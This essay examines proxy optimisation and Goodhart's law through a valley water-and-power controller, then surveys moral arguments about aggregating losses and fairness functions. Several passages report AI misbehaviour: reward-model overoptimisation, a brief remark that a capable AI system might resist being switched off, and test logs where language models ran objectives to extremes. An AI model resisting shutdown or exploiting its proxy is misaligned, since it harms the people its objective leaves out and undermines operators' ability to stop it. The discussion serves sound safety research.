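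Actual Balance compares the result of optimisation with the current state. It holds if some omitted feature is now above its floor and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. In that case, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the reliability example, the best state with the farms at zero scores 4.25, so Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), which scores 6, and fails at (2, 2), which scores 4. The condition requires only that people can rank the states from better to worse.

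To make Minimal Balance plausible, Neth imagines the features as people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. True utility represents the best settlement for everyone, while the proxy represents the best settlement for those included in the negotiation, which leaves out the omitted features. Minimal Balance then amounts to the claim that a good settlement leaves at least one of the excluded parties with something. In the valley, the negotiation includes the town and the estate but excludes the farm and the picking crew.

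The comparison is a good one, but the two conditions give less protection than it suggests. Minimal Balance requires only one omitted feature to be above its floor, so it can hold when the best plan gives the farm some water and the crew no work. Actual Balance depends on where people start. If the farms have already lost nearly everything, for example at (3.9, 0.1), true utility is 4, and taking their last tenth of a unit can raise it to 4.25. Actual Balance then fails, and by this measure the valley has improved. Neth deliberately sets aside the question of whether *x* + *y* is the right measure, and therefore whether a gain in reliability can make up for the end of the farms. He assumes that there is some correct way of trading one person's well-being against another's.

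### Where the theorems stop

These results concern the long run and give no rate, so a controller might take one season or a century to ruin the farms. Neth points out that calculating a rate would require much more specific assumptions about how the optimiser moves. The theorems also don't guarantee any initial improvement, since a controller that begins at the best plan makes things worse with its first step.

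They also assume that everything competes for the same scarce resources. If the packing shed had its own solar panels and battery, cutting the crew's hours would free no power for the town, so it would not improve the controller's objective. Buying a battery could protect the crew even if the objective did not include them.

The proxy must also always increase with more of what it covers. The valley's score doesn't meet this condition, because it rewards a steady total and peaks when the total is constant. Once the controller has shifted all of the town's swings onto the farm, the score is perfect and the controller has no reason to take more. By then, the farm is already dry in the hot weeks. Still, this suggests that a target the system can reach and then leave alone ("keep reserves above this level") is safer than an instruction to build up reserves without limit. If the system can't reach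 the target, it behaves as it would under the unlimited instruction.

### Correlated proxies and Goodhart's law

So far the proxy has been a part of true utility. Designers often instead use a measure that people don't value for itself but that usually moves with what they do value. Neth calls this a correlated proxy. Schools use test scores this way, and universities use publication counts.

Theorem 1 covers these proxies too, because its proof doesn't require true utility to depend on the features in the proxy. In the valley, records from before the controller may show that small farms did well in years of high reliability. Good rains would have caused both. A designer could reasonably conclude that reliability is a fair proxy for how well the farms do. But the controller can't make it rain, so it raises reliability by holding back the farms' water, and the correlation disappears.

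This is one form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less trustworthy once people aim at it. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about the management of money in Britain. Neth adds a mechanism, in which the optimiser raises the measure by sacrificing whatever it leaves out. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this rise and fall in language models trained against a reward model, a learned function that predicts which outputs people prefer. Neth cites their curves as a more realistic case of the pattern in his own example.

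### Counting everything at the wrong rate

The obvious response is to measure the missing features. Neth suggests deciding whether this is worth the money by comparing its cost with the ideal proxy loss, which is the difference between the best achievable true utility and the true utility that results from optimising the proxy. In the reliability example this loss is 2.40, so the valley should pay to measure the farms and optimise for true utility if doing so would cost less than that.

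Including a feature in the objective doesn't guarantee that optimisation will preserve it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) studied proxies that include every feature people care about and differ from true utility only in how they trade one feature against another. In one example, a restaurant system counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. With the wrong trade-off, its best plan can still be to serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

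The reliability example shows how wrong the rate has to be before measuring the farms makes no difference. Suppose the designers measure the farms perfectly but give reliability too much weight. At four times its true weight, the controller stops at (4, 2), with a true utility of 6. At nine times, it stops at (4.17, 1). At nineteen times or more, it stops at (4.25, 0), the same point it reaches when the farms aren't measured.

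Cross and colleagues prove that a proxy omitting some features can do as much damage as the worst efficient plan, where a plan is efficient if it can't improve one feature without reducing another. A proxy that covers every feature at least guarantees an efficient plan. They stress that they have shown only that proxies this harmful exist, and that estimating how often training produces one would need further assumptions.

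### Changing the proxy as conditions change

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, the simpler of which is to forbid the machine to alter any omitted feature. From (3, 3), the controller could then use only the spare resources, and it would stop at (3.58, 3), where true utility is close to its maximum. But this rule, like the general penalty on change that Amodei and colleagues suggested, can't protect a feature nobody has described. Some omitted features also ought to change, such as the crew's hours, which should rise at harvest.

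Their other remedy is for a person to review the machine at regular intervals and either give it a new proxy or switch it off. This alone guarantees very little, since a machine could do enormous damage for a tiny gain before the first review. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. So they also assume that the machine is efficient, meaning it takes from omitted features only what it can turn into gains on the proxy. The reviewer then picks the features with the highest current sensitivity for the new proxy. For small enough changes, a higher proxy now means higher true utility, and the reviewer chooses again before the machine has gone too far.

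With both remedies together, the process provably reaches the best state. At each review the proxy contains the most and least sensitive features, and the machine leaves the other features unchanged. In the valley at (4, 2), a small amount of resources does four times as much good on the farms as for reliability. The reviewer would have the controller trade reliability for better conditions on the farms until the two were equally sensitive, which happens at (3.32, 3.32).

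Neth replies that this assumes away the original problem. The reviewer must be able to measure every feature, because any of them may be needed in the next proxy. Comparing sensitivities also requires knowing true utility, and if designers knew that, they could have used it from the start. He adds that the convergence proof relies on the compactness condition he rejects.

His criticism is decisive against the guarantee but less decisive against the practice, because a reviewer with a rough idea that the farms are now worse off than the town can shift the proxy in the right direction without exact figures. But that doesn't help the crew if nobody has listed their hours.

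### Using several proxies

Designers can also require the system to do well on several proxies at once. Neth notes that machine-learning researchers already do this. It should help when the proxies fail in different ways, since a plan that exploits a flaw in one will probably score poorly on another.

In the valley, the designers could use average reliability, reliability in the worst week and total farm output. A controller that closed the farm's gate all summer would do badly on worst-week reliability if the designers calculated it separately for each user. But all three figures come from meters and harvest records, and none includes a picker's lost afternoon. Adding more measures from the same sources wouldn't change that. Neth concludes more generally that all the proxies in a set can miss a feature that nobody can measure. Designers can try to infer such features from what people do,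 or have the system produce several plans for people to compare, but both methods rely on information from outside the proxies.

### Stopping when things get worse

Neth prefers what he calls "chill optimization", in which an operator builds the best proxy available, starts optimising, stops if things get worse, and then looks for a better proxy. The operator needs to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its exact value. Starting from (3, 3), an operator who noticed the decline immediately would stop at 6.58.

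Neth acknowledges the weaknesses. The effects may arrive late or have another cause. An institution can also have legal reasons to continue with a failing measure. A capable AI system might resist being switched off, although Neth thinks this problem is easier than designing an ideal proxy for every situation.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, are more pessimistic. They argue that nobody can predict where a proxy will become harmful, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a firm limit on optimisation, because the harm they fear is a permanent loss of control. How much this matters for other systems depends on whether people can undo the damage. An operator who finds out in August that the farm's gate has been closed too often can open it again, but that won't bring back any fruit trees that have already died.

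Designers can limit optimisation without knowing where the turning point is. Cross and colleagues point to quantilizers, which pick from a top fraction of the available actions, say the best tenth, instead of always taking the best one. If most of the high-scoring plans in the valley leave the farms some water, a controller that picks among those plans will usually leave them some too.

The reliability example suggests another rule of thumb: stop optimising when the measured score is barely improving. Between (4, 2) and the end, reliability improves by only 6% while the farms lose everything they have left. Operators who followed this rule would avoid most of that loss, even if they knew nothing about the farms. The rule works here because each extra unit of reliability takes more resources than the last. If each unit took the same amount from the farms, the score would rise steadily to the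 end, and operators couldn't tell from it when to stop.

### Who in the valley would notice

Somebody has to notice that things are getting worse before the controller can be stopped, and the people best able to stop it have the least reason to. Its operators see a rising score, and households in the town have a steadier water supply and fewer power cuts.

The estate's manager knows more, including that fruit is spoiling and that the crew keeps going home at noon. The manager may well complain about the fruit, and the crew would benefit if the complaint succeeded. But the estate receives the farm's water in dry weeks and saves the wages of the people it sends home, so the manager's complaints will understate the harm to the farm and the crew.

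The farming family notices as soon as the gate closes, but they have difficulty proving the cause. In a dry year, people expect a farm at the end of the canal to struggle, and the operators can point to a chart showing that reliability across the valley is improving. The pickers know exactly how many hours' pay they have lost, but they may not know that a controller caused the power cuts, and they leave when the season ends.

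Some of the damage appears only later. If the pickers find steadier work elsewhere, the estate may be short of labour next summer, as cotton growers in the Murray–Darling Basin were after the drought. To find the cause, somebody would have to connect the shortage with how a computer levelled power demand a year earlier.

Neth's rule is that "we" should stop when we notice things getting worse. That "we" is likely to leave out the people the proxy omits, since designers who didn't think to count the crew probably won't think to ask them. The rule would work better if the farm and the crew could report losses directly to someone with the authority to pause the controller. They would need to do so while a pause could still save the harvest.

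### Tests with language models

Neth expects AI to make proxy failure more serious because developers optimise AI systems very hard and deploy them very widely. But language models differ from the optimiser in the theorems. They learn from human writing and take their goals largely from instructions, so they might behave more moderately.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2026) tested this with four simple games. Two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, each played ten trials of 100 steps. At every step the model received the full history and a separate reward for each objective, and replied with one or two whole numbers. Most of the work was done at a hackathon in early 2025.

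In one game, the models harvested a resource that regrows faster when more of it remains. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much. GPT-4o mini often let the stock grow to its limit and then harvested too little, repeating the same short sequence of numbers. In another game, both models mostly kept a single quantity near a target while random events pushed it up and down.

The models did much worse with two quantities, even though neither quantity affected the other. They earned one point for each unit consumed and lost ten for each unit above the target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities near their targets for about forty steps, then began adding to the second whether it needed more or not. That quantity ended more than 200 units above its target of 100. In another trial, the additions kept growing, and the quantity ended almost 11,000 units too high. Near the end of that trial,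 the model was gaining about 300 points for consumption on most steps and losing about 110,000 for the excess.

In the last game, models divided up to ten units per step between two stockpiles, with diminishing returns on each and a penalty for imbalance. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave everything to the first stockpile from the eleventh step on and finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. It earned about 254 points from harvesting, while an even split would have earned about 337 under the game's formula. The imbalance penalty was far larger than that shortfall. On the final step, the model gained less than one point from its harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. Telling the models outright that balance was beneficial improved the results but didn't prevent such failures.

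None of this tests Theorem 1, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose didn't omit any objectives. The models received a separate reward for each one and still neglected some. So adding the crew's hours to the valley's objective might not be enough if a language model were running the controller. Maier and colleagues make the related point that, in practice, training never produces a model that satisfies its objective exactly, however well the designers wrote it.

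The evidence is limited. Pihlakas and Kuriakose identified the failures by reading the logs, and they published selected extracts without overall failure rates. Some trials went well throughout, and both models are now old. The cause is also uncertain. The rising numbers could come from a model trying to maximise something or from one simply continuing the pattern of its earlier answers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose consider both explanations, as well as the possibility that training teaches models to add rewards together, which can make it look best to put everything into one objective.

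More recent evidence is mixed. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still lists "goal drift", or straying from the original task, among the failures of language models on long jobs. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (2026), five newer models played a grid game with hidden information and unreliable observations. They balanced finishing the game against taking fewer steps and avoiding penalties, although they were never explicitly optimising for efficiency or score. So language models, unlike the optimiser in Theorem 1, may give some weight to things that their stated goal omits. But a model could easily have learned from other games to value finishing quickly and avoiding penalties. A test closer to the valley would leave a third party out of the instructions, let the model gain by harming them, and record whether it did.

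## Whether many small gains can justify one large loss

Even a complete and accurate score can leave the small farm without water, because other people's gains can outweigh its loss. Suppose a heatwave has left the valley's canal so low that water reaches the farm only with pumps, and running them would cut off power to 10,000 households for an hour. If the controller leaves the pumps off, the farm loses its crop for the year. Suppose the designers have measured every loss correctly on one scale, counting each household's hour without power as 1 and the farm's lost crop as 1,000. The households' losses would total 10,000, so a controller that minimises total loss leaves the pumps off, as it would whenever the outage would affect more than 1,000 households.

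Philosophers call this adding up of different people's gains and losses aggregation.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known formal argument for aggregation in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His theorem, which Mongin (1994) restates, has three premises. Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which are conditions for consistent choice under risk. Someone who satisfies them ranks gambles by expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. A planner who ranks outcomes for the whole group satisfies the same axioms. Finally, if every person is indifferent between two options, so is the planner, a condition called Pareto indifference. It follows that the planner's score for any outcome *x* is a weighted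 sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W(x) = \sum_{i} a_i\,u_i(x) + b$$

Pareto indifference requires the planner to give the same score to any two options that give everyone the same utilities, so the score can depend only on those utilities. Each person's utility for a fair coin toss between two outcomes is halfway between their utilities for the outcomes, and the planner's score for the toss is halfway between the planner's scores for them. The function that turns utilities into the planner's score therefore preserves halfway points, so it must be a weighted sum of the utilities plus a constant.

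The theorem doesn't determine the weights. They are all positive under a stronger premise, that the planner favours anything that benefits someone and harms nobody. Equal weights also require an assumption of impartiality and a way to compare one person's utility with another's.

The axioms also rule out infinitely bad losses. A farmer who prefers an hour of power to none must accept some tiny risk of losing the crop to get it, however bad that loss would be. People seem to make such choices when they drive to the shops despite the risk of a fatal accident. If the farm's loss is finite, small gains to enough households will outweigh it.

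Anyone who wants to resist this conclusion has to reject a premise. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond rejected the planner's axioms. Suppose one of two similar farms must lose its water, and the planner doesn't mind which. The axioms then require the planner to be indifferent between choosing a farm and tossing a coin, although a toss would give each farm a chance of keeping its water. Diamond thought the toss was fairer, and many people would agree.

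Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted the theorem's mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. Utility in the theorem describes how people choose among gambles, and it may not measure how well their lives go. Suppose everyone starts with 100 units of well-being, and the farmer would lose all of them while each household would lose one. If utility is the square root of well-being, the farmer's utility falls by 10 and each household's by about 0.05. The farmer's loss then equals the combined losses of about 200 households when measured in utility, but only 100 when measured in well-being.

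Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) defend the theorem's relevance. They start with a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes and assume that it extends to a ranking of gambles that satisfies Harsanyi's conditions. The theorem then implies that outcomes are ranked by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This argument helps a utilitarian more than someone who doubts the original ranking. The dispute matters less for the farm than it might seem, because it changes how many households are needed but not whether there could be enough of them.

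### Who gains over many decisions

Harsanyi also argued from the choice people would make behind a veil of ignorance. Suppose you had an equal chance of being the farmer or any one of the 10,000 households. Your expected loss would be about 0.1 if the controller sacrificed the farm and about 1 if it cut the power. You would choose to keep the power on, which also gives the smaller total loss.

Real people know who they are, but repeated decisions can have a similar effect. Imagine a group of 100 people in which, with each decision, one randomly chosen person loses 50 units and each of the others gains 1. Each person's chance of being worse off than at the start is roughly one in four after 100 decisions and about one in 300 after 1,000. In 1941, the economist John Hicks similarly argued that if a community kept choosing the more productive option, nearly everyone could be expected to come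 out ahead eventually.

This is a serious argument for totals, because a rule that protected whoever stood to lose most from each decision would block all 1,000 and leave almost everyone poorer. But it works only if the losses fall on different people over time. In the valley they tend to fall on the same farm, because it is at the end of the canal. People must also survive their losses and be present to collect the later gains. A farm that goes bankrupt in the second year gets nothing from the next 998 decisions, and a picker who spends six weeks a year in the valley shares in only a few of them.

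### When winners could compensate losers

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. This test does not depend on losses evening out. John Hicks developed a related version, in which a change counts as an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the winners to give it up. The Kaldor–Hicks test is the usual justification for benefit-cost analysis.

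Suppose each household would pay $8 to avoid the power cut, for a total of $80,000, and the farm's crop is worth $60,000 to the family. If each household gave the family $6, the family would lose nothing overall and every household would still be $2 better off. Under the test, the controller should therefore leave the pumps off.

The test is attractive because it separates making the valley richer from deciding how to share the gains. A government can approve the productive plan and compensate the losers through taxes, instead of rejecting useful projects one at a time. Kaldor treated whether to pay compensation as a political decision.

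The test gives the same answer whether or not the households pay the family. If they do pay, nobody has suffered a large loss for the sake of many small gains, and the plan hardly needs a controversial moral defence. If they don't, the family has lost $60,000, and it doesn't help them that the town could have afforded to replace it.

The answer also depends on what people can pay and what they already own. Suppose each household valued the hour at only $4, or $40,000 in all, and the family could raise at most $20,000. The test would then leave the right with whoever already had it. If the farm had a right to the water, the town couldn't afford to buy it out, and if the town had a right to uninterrupted power, the family couldn't afford to buy the hour.

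The picking crew is in a weaker position than the farm because, like the farm workers affected by the Murray–Darling buybacks, it has no water right to sell. An analyst can count a picker's lost wages, and the winners may be able to cover them many times over. But no transaction requires anyone to find the picker, who may have left the valley before officials design a compensation scheme. A designer who uses this test to justify the controller's choices should therefore build the payments into the plan, including payments to people who own nothing in the valley.

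### The separateness of persons

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a principle that makes sense for one person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful hour at the dentist to avoid years of toothache, because they also get the benefit. When the farm loses its crop so that the town can keep its lights on, the farmer bears the loss and other people get the benefit. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that there is no social entity that undergoes a sacrifice for its own good, only different people with their own lives.

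Rawls and Nozick both appealed to the separateness of persons, but Rawls defended institutions that benefit the worst off, while Nozick thought that taxing some people to help others violated their rights. A designer therefore can't tell from that idea alone which alternative to totals to adopt.

Defenders of aggregation can also accept that people are separate. They add up the households' losses because each household matters as much as the farm, and they can point out that cutting the power would impose an uncompensated loss on 10,000 separate households. The objection seems to need a further claim, that a large loss to one person matters more than small losses to many. One way to support this claim is to compare people's losses in pairs, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested. But *Competing Claims and the Separateness of Persons* (2022) argues that Nagel's case for such comparisons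 rests on an interpretation of equality, not on separateness.

### Taurek and the coin toss

The most radical rejection of aggregation is Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). He imagines having a drug that can save either one man, David, who needs all of it, or five other people, who need a fifth each. Taurek thinks that if David owned the drug, he could keep it without wronging anyone. Another owner could also choose to give it to David, so there can be no general duty to save the five. If all six were strangers, Taurek would toss a coin to give each an equal chance, even if there were fifty people instead of five.

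In Taurek's example, David responds to the claim that five deaths are worse than one by asking, "Worse for whom?" None of the five would lose more than one life. Likewise, many minor headaches, each felt by a different person, do not add up to a migraine for anyone.

Parfit's *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) examines the step from what David may do to what anyone else may do. Suppose a rescuer can save either one stranger's life or another's arm. Even if the second stranger may save his own arm, it doesn't follow that the rescuer may save it for him, because the rescuer's own arm isn't at stake and he can't claim the same right to favour the stranger's. *Counting the Numbers Fairly* (2012) adds that even if five deaths are not a greater loss to anyone than one, the additional people who die should count for something.

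A moral theory can also give numbers a role without adding up interests. In *Numbers without aggregation*, Henning argues that the people at risk have claims to a say in the rescue because of what they stand to lose, and he uses those claims to defend saving the greater number.

Taurek's view only partly supports the farm's case. He would refuse to add up the households' lost hours, but he says he isn't arguing for sparing someone just because that person's pain is greater.

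### Scanlon's transmitter room

T. M. Scanlon gives priority to the greater individual loss. His *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), quoted in Bertram's *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006), describes Jones, a technician trapped under equipment in a television station. Jones's hand is mashed, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Freeing him means shutting down the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that will last another hour. Waiting won't make his injury worse, but the shocks will continue.

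Scanlon's theory, a form of contractualism, is that an action is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A principle that would leave Jones there is acceptable only if nobody could reasonably reject it.
2. People may object to a principle on the basis of what it would do to them individually, but may not combine their objections with other people's.
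3. Jones can object to an hour of severe pain.
4. A viewer can object to missing fifteen minutes of football.
5. Jones's objection is stronger than any viewer's.
6. Jones can therefore reasonably reject the principle, and the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

Someone who adds up losses may well want to free Jones too, but can't promise to do so however large the audience is. If his hour of pain were as bad as interrupting the match for a million viewers, they would have to leave him there when two million were watching.

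Most of the dispute is over the second premise, which excludes the total from the start. Bertram doubts that the example works as an appeal to common moral convictions, but his remark is a brief joke made during a World Cup and is hardly evidence of what most people think. The premise also creates a difficulty when the losses are equal, because each of five people facing death has the same objection as one person facing death. Scanlon rejects Taurek's coin toss, arguing that a rule that ignores the extra people fails to give each of their claims the same moral force.

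### Adding only the claims that are close enough

Many people think the number of people affected matters for some losses but not for others. Frances Kamm developed this idea in the 1990s as the Principle of Irrelevant Utilities, which excludes gains and losses that are too small compared with what someone else has at stake. Scanlon also allows the number of people to count when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. Philosophers call these views partial or limited aggregation.

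*How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) sets out a view called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone who stands to gain or lose has a claim. A person's claim is stronger the more help would benefit them and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The decision-maker chooses the option that satisfies the greatest sum of relevant claims, weighted by strength.

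Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, decides which claims are relevant by asking what a person could permissibly do if the choice were theirs. A person may use their own medicine to prevent their paraplegia even if a stranger will die without it, but is not permitted to do so to cure a mild headache. Voorhoeve therefore concludes that enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh one death, but no number of mild headaches can.

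Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people, most recruited from philosophy students and a philosophy mailing list. The survey asked whether each of several conditions could outweigh one death if enough people had it.

| View | Enough paraplegia? | Enough headaches? | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totals, including those with some extra weight for the worst off | Yes | Yes | 4% |
| Partial aggregation | Yes | No | 64% |
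| Always help the worst off | No | No | 31% |

Voorhoeve acknowledges that the sample was far from representative, and people who already cared about the question were probably more likely to answer. But the low support for totals is striking because the respondents had probably heard the arguments for using them.

In the valley, a householder couldn't justify refusing to give up an hour of power to save a neighbour's whole crop. The 10,000 households' claims would therefore be irrelevant, and the controller should run the pumps, even if another million similar households were added.

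But suppose twelve of the households have someone who depends on electrical medical equipment and would need an emergency trip to hospital. If each of their claims has a strength of 100, and any claim at least a twentieth as strong as the farm's is relevant, all twelve count. Together they come to 1,200, more than the farm's 1,000, so the power should stay on. A designer who recorded only the average household's loss, about 1.1, would miss them. Partial aggregation therefore requires more information about individuals than a total does. The threshold of a twentieth is invented, and choosing a real one would be a moral judgment.

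Voorhoeve uses similar reasoning against Daniel Hausman, who objected that partial aggregation implies public health systems are wrong to treat minor ailments. Among millions of colds, some will turn into dangerous lung infections, and those risks can justify treatment. Minor treatments may also make people more willing to pay for the system. When neither reason applies, Voorhoeve accepts that treating minor ailments is wrong. In 1990, Oregon officials caused public outrage when they ranked treatments for Medicaid, the public programme for poorer patients, by cost-effectiveness and recommended capping teeth ahead of treating fatal appendicitis.

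### Inconsistent choices

Partial aggregation can make the choice between two options depend on a third that nobody will choose. Suppose a rescuer can save either a thousand people from paraplegia or a billion people from losing a finger, and saving the fingers matters more. If a third option is to save one person from death, the fingers become irrelevant, and the rescuer should save the thousand. John Halstead, among others, finds it perplexing that the rescuer should have to find out whether the dying person can be saved, when the rescuer will let that person die either way.

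Voorhoeve replies that promises can work the same way. You may refuse to lend your spare room to an asylum seeker because you want your privacy. If you have promised the room to an old friend, you may no longer keep it empty, but you may break your promise in order to take in the asylum seeker. The promise rules out keeping the room empty even though you end up breaking it. The comparison shows that such a pattern needn't be irrational, but it doesn't settle whether a dying person's claim should work like a promise.

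*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) raises a harder problem for groups whose members have different things at stake. A lifeboat is on its way to save 100 people from mild impairment rather than ten people from severe impairment. The crew then learns that the first group also includes someone who is dying. If a claim counts only when it is relevant to the strongest claim in any group, the 100 mild impairments no longer count. The ten severe impairments outweigh the one death, so the boat should turn around, and adding a dying person has made the first group less worth saving.

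Comparing each claim only with those in the opposing group avoids this result but creates another problem. Suppose ten severe impairments just outweigh one death. Add one person with a mild impairment to the dying person's side and a billion such people to the other side. The billion claims don't count, because they are compared with a death. The single claim does count, because it is compared with severe impairments, and it could tip the decision towards the dying person's side. Tomlin tries further rules and suspects that none can avoid both kinds of problem. Mann replies in *The relevance view*, defending and extending partial aggregation.

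Joe Horton objects that partial aggregation can give different answers depending on how decisions are grouped. Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, illustrates this with hospital wards. Five people about to lose a limb outweigh one who will die, and a thousand about to lose a finger outweigh a hundred facing paraplegia, so a hospital that makes these two decisions separately should save the limbs and the fingers. But if it weighs the death against the fingers and the paraplegia against the limbs, it should save the dying person and the hundred facing paraplegia. Hart concludes that every form of partial aggregation has this problem, but he doesn't consider it fatal because combining things can change their value. A football team of weaker players, for example, can win because they play well together.

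Hart's reply may be enough for the moral theory, but it leaves a practical problem for the valley. A controller that applies the rule street by street could produce a different decision from one that applies it to the whole valley at once, even if the losses are the same. Its designers would have to choose the grouping, and could easily do so without realising that it was a moral choice.

### One decision or a standing policy

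Grouping matters over time as well. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, imagines three choices, made on successive days, and known in advance:

| Day | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life |

Suppose saving twenty arms outweighs saving a life, saving twenty fingers outweighs saving an arm, and saving any number of fingers never outweighs saving a life, with ties going to the smaller injuries. Someone who judges each day's choice separately will save 40 arms rather than two lives on one day, 1,600 fingers rather than 80 arms on another, and one life rather than 3,200 fingers on a third. Together, the rejected options would have saved exactly twice as many lives, arms and fingers.

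Wu argues that a series of permissible choices needn't add up to a permissible plan. For example, nobody has to give up a tiny fraction of a cent so that one stranger can gain a dollar. But someone who refused enough of these requests could save one dollar in total while denying a dollar each to an enormous number of strangers. This is a reasonable defence of someone who meets choices one at a time, but it works less well for a controller that can plan a whole week of choices and compare the results in advance.

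Horton makes a related argument about risk. Most people would cure a stranger's headache even if doing so carried a minuscule chance of killing someone else. Suppose this choice is repeated, and each cure gives a different person one ticket in a lottery whose winner will die. Once all the tickets are gone, somebody is certain to die in exchange for a vast number of cured headaches, which partial aggregation forbids. An automated system can make a vast number of such choices quickly. A controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so if each decision carried a one-in-a-million chance of ruining a farm, it would ruin one about once a decade on average.

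It may matter whether anyone knows who the victim will be. Ethicists distinguish an identified victim, such as a trapped miner, from a statistical victim, such as one of the unknown people a safer road would save. Johann Frick argues in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) that a risky policy should be judged by the prospects it gives each person beforehand. He imagines a million children exposed to a deadly virus. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. The second vaccine could give every child better prospects, although about a thousand would probably die. If doctors already knew which thousand would die, those children would have a powerful objection.

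Critics reply that a death is no less serious because nobody could name the victim in advance. Frick's view also seems to let designers make a policy easier to justify by avoiding information about whom it would harm. Frick requires each stage of a policy to be justifiable when someone carries it out, which limits what a lottery can justify. Drawing names for a fatal medical experiment might give everyone good prospects at the start, but the doctors would eventually have to force a particular person to take part.

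In the valley, a policy that always minimises total loss doesn't distribute risk the way the second vaccine does. Anyone with a map of the canal can predict that the farm at the end will lose most often. The pickers' losses are harder to see in any one decision, because losing an afternoon's pay may be close enough in seriousness to several evenings of weak water pressure that the town's claims count and outweigh the pickers'. Over a summer, however, twenty lost afternoons could leave a picker unable to pay the rent, while twenty evenings of weak pressure might still be only a nuisance. The designers would find this only if they added up the policy's effects on each person before comparing people.

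## Fairness functions, weights and guaranteed minimums

After adding up a policy's effects on each person, designers still need a way to compare policies that favour different people. A welfare function does this by combining everyone's well-being into one score. The simplest is a plain sum, while others give more weight to gains for people who have little. Designers can also keep the sum and guarantee each person a minimum.

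### Twelve units of water

Suppose the controller has 12 units of water to divide between the estate and the small farm. Each unit adds 3 to the estate's well-being, or utility, and 1 to the farm's. A controller that maximises the sum sends all the water to the estate, for a total of 36.

Economists and network engineers often replace the sum with a formula from the alpha-fair family:

$$W_\alpha(u) = \sum_i \frac{u_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1), \qquad W_1(u) = \sum_i \log u_i$$

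*u<sub>i</sub>* is person *i*'s utility, and *α* sets how quickly further gains lose value as someone becomes better off. When *α* is 0, the formula is the sum of the utilities. When *α* is 1, maximising it is the same as maximising their product, which John Nash proposed in 1950 as the solution to a bargaining problem. As *α* grows without limit, only the worst-off person matters, a rule called maximin that people usually associate with Rawls.

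The best split for any *α* comes from moving a little water from the estate to the farm. The estate loses three times as much utility as the farm gains, but the formula multiplies each small change by *u*<sup>−*α*</sup>, which is larger for whoever has less. The controller stops moving water when the two effects balance:

$$3\,u_{\text{estate}}^{-\alpha} = u_{\text{farm}}^{-\alpha}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{u_{\text{estate}}}{u_{\text{farm}}} = 3^{1/\alpha}$$

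| Rule | Water (estate, farm) | Utility (estate, farm) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (*α* = 0) | 12, 0 | 36, 0 | 36 |
| *α* = ½ | 9, 3 | 27, 3 | 30 |
| Nash product (*α* = 1) | 6, 6 | 18, 6 | 24 |
| *α* = 2 | 4.4, 7.6 | 13.2, 7.6 | 20.8 |
| Maximin | 3, 9 | 9, 9 | 18 |

Under maximin the farm gets three times as much water as the estate, because it needs three times as much to reach the same utility. The right choice of *α* depends on the moral arguments about adding up gains and losses, and none of these formulas determines it.

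### Units of well-being

Using the numbers 3 and 1 assumes that the estate's well-being can be compared with the farm's. If the designers decide that a unit of water adds 9 to the farm's utility instead of 1, maximizing the sum gives all the water to the farm. Maximin gives the farm 3 units of water instead of 9, and with *α* = 2 its share drops from 7.6 to 4.4. Only the Nash product still divides the water equally, because multiplying the farm's utility by nine multiplies the product for every plan by nine, which doesn't change the ranking of the plans.

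*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, a 2025 manuscript, explains the Nash solution in terms of percentages, which don't depend on the size of the unit. At a "proportionally fair" allocation, no feasible change produces percentage gains that total more than the percentage losses. In a move from (27, 3) to (24, 4), for example, the estate loses 11% and the farm gains 33%, so (27, 3) can't be the Nash solution.

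Nash's rule avoids comparing units of utility, but designers must still decide where zero is. If the farming family also has a private well that gives it 6 units of utility whatever the controller does, maximizing the Nash product of total utilities gives the farm only 3 units of canal water. If the designers count only what each side gains from the canal, the split goes back to 6 each.

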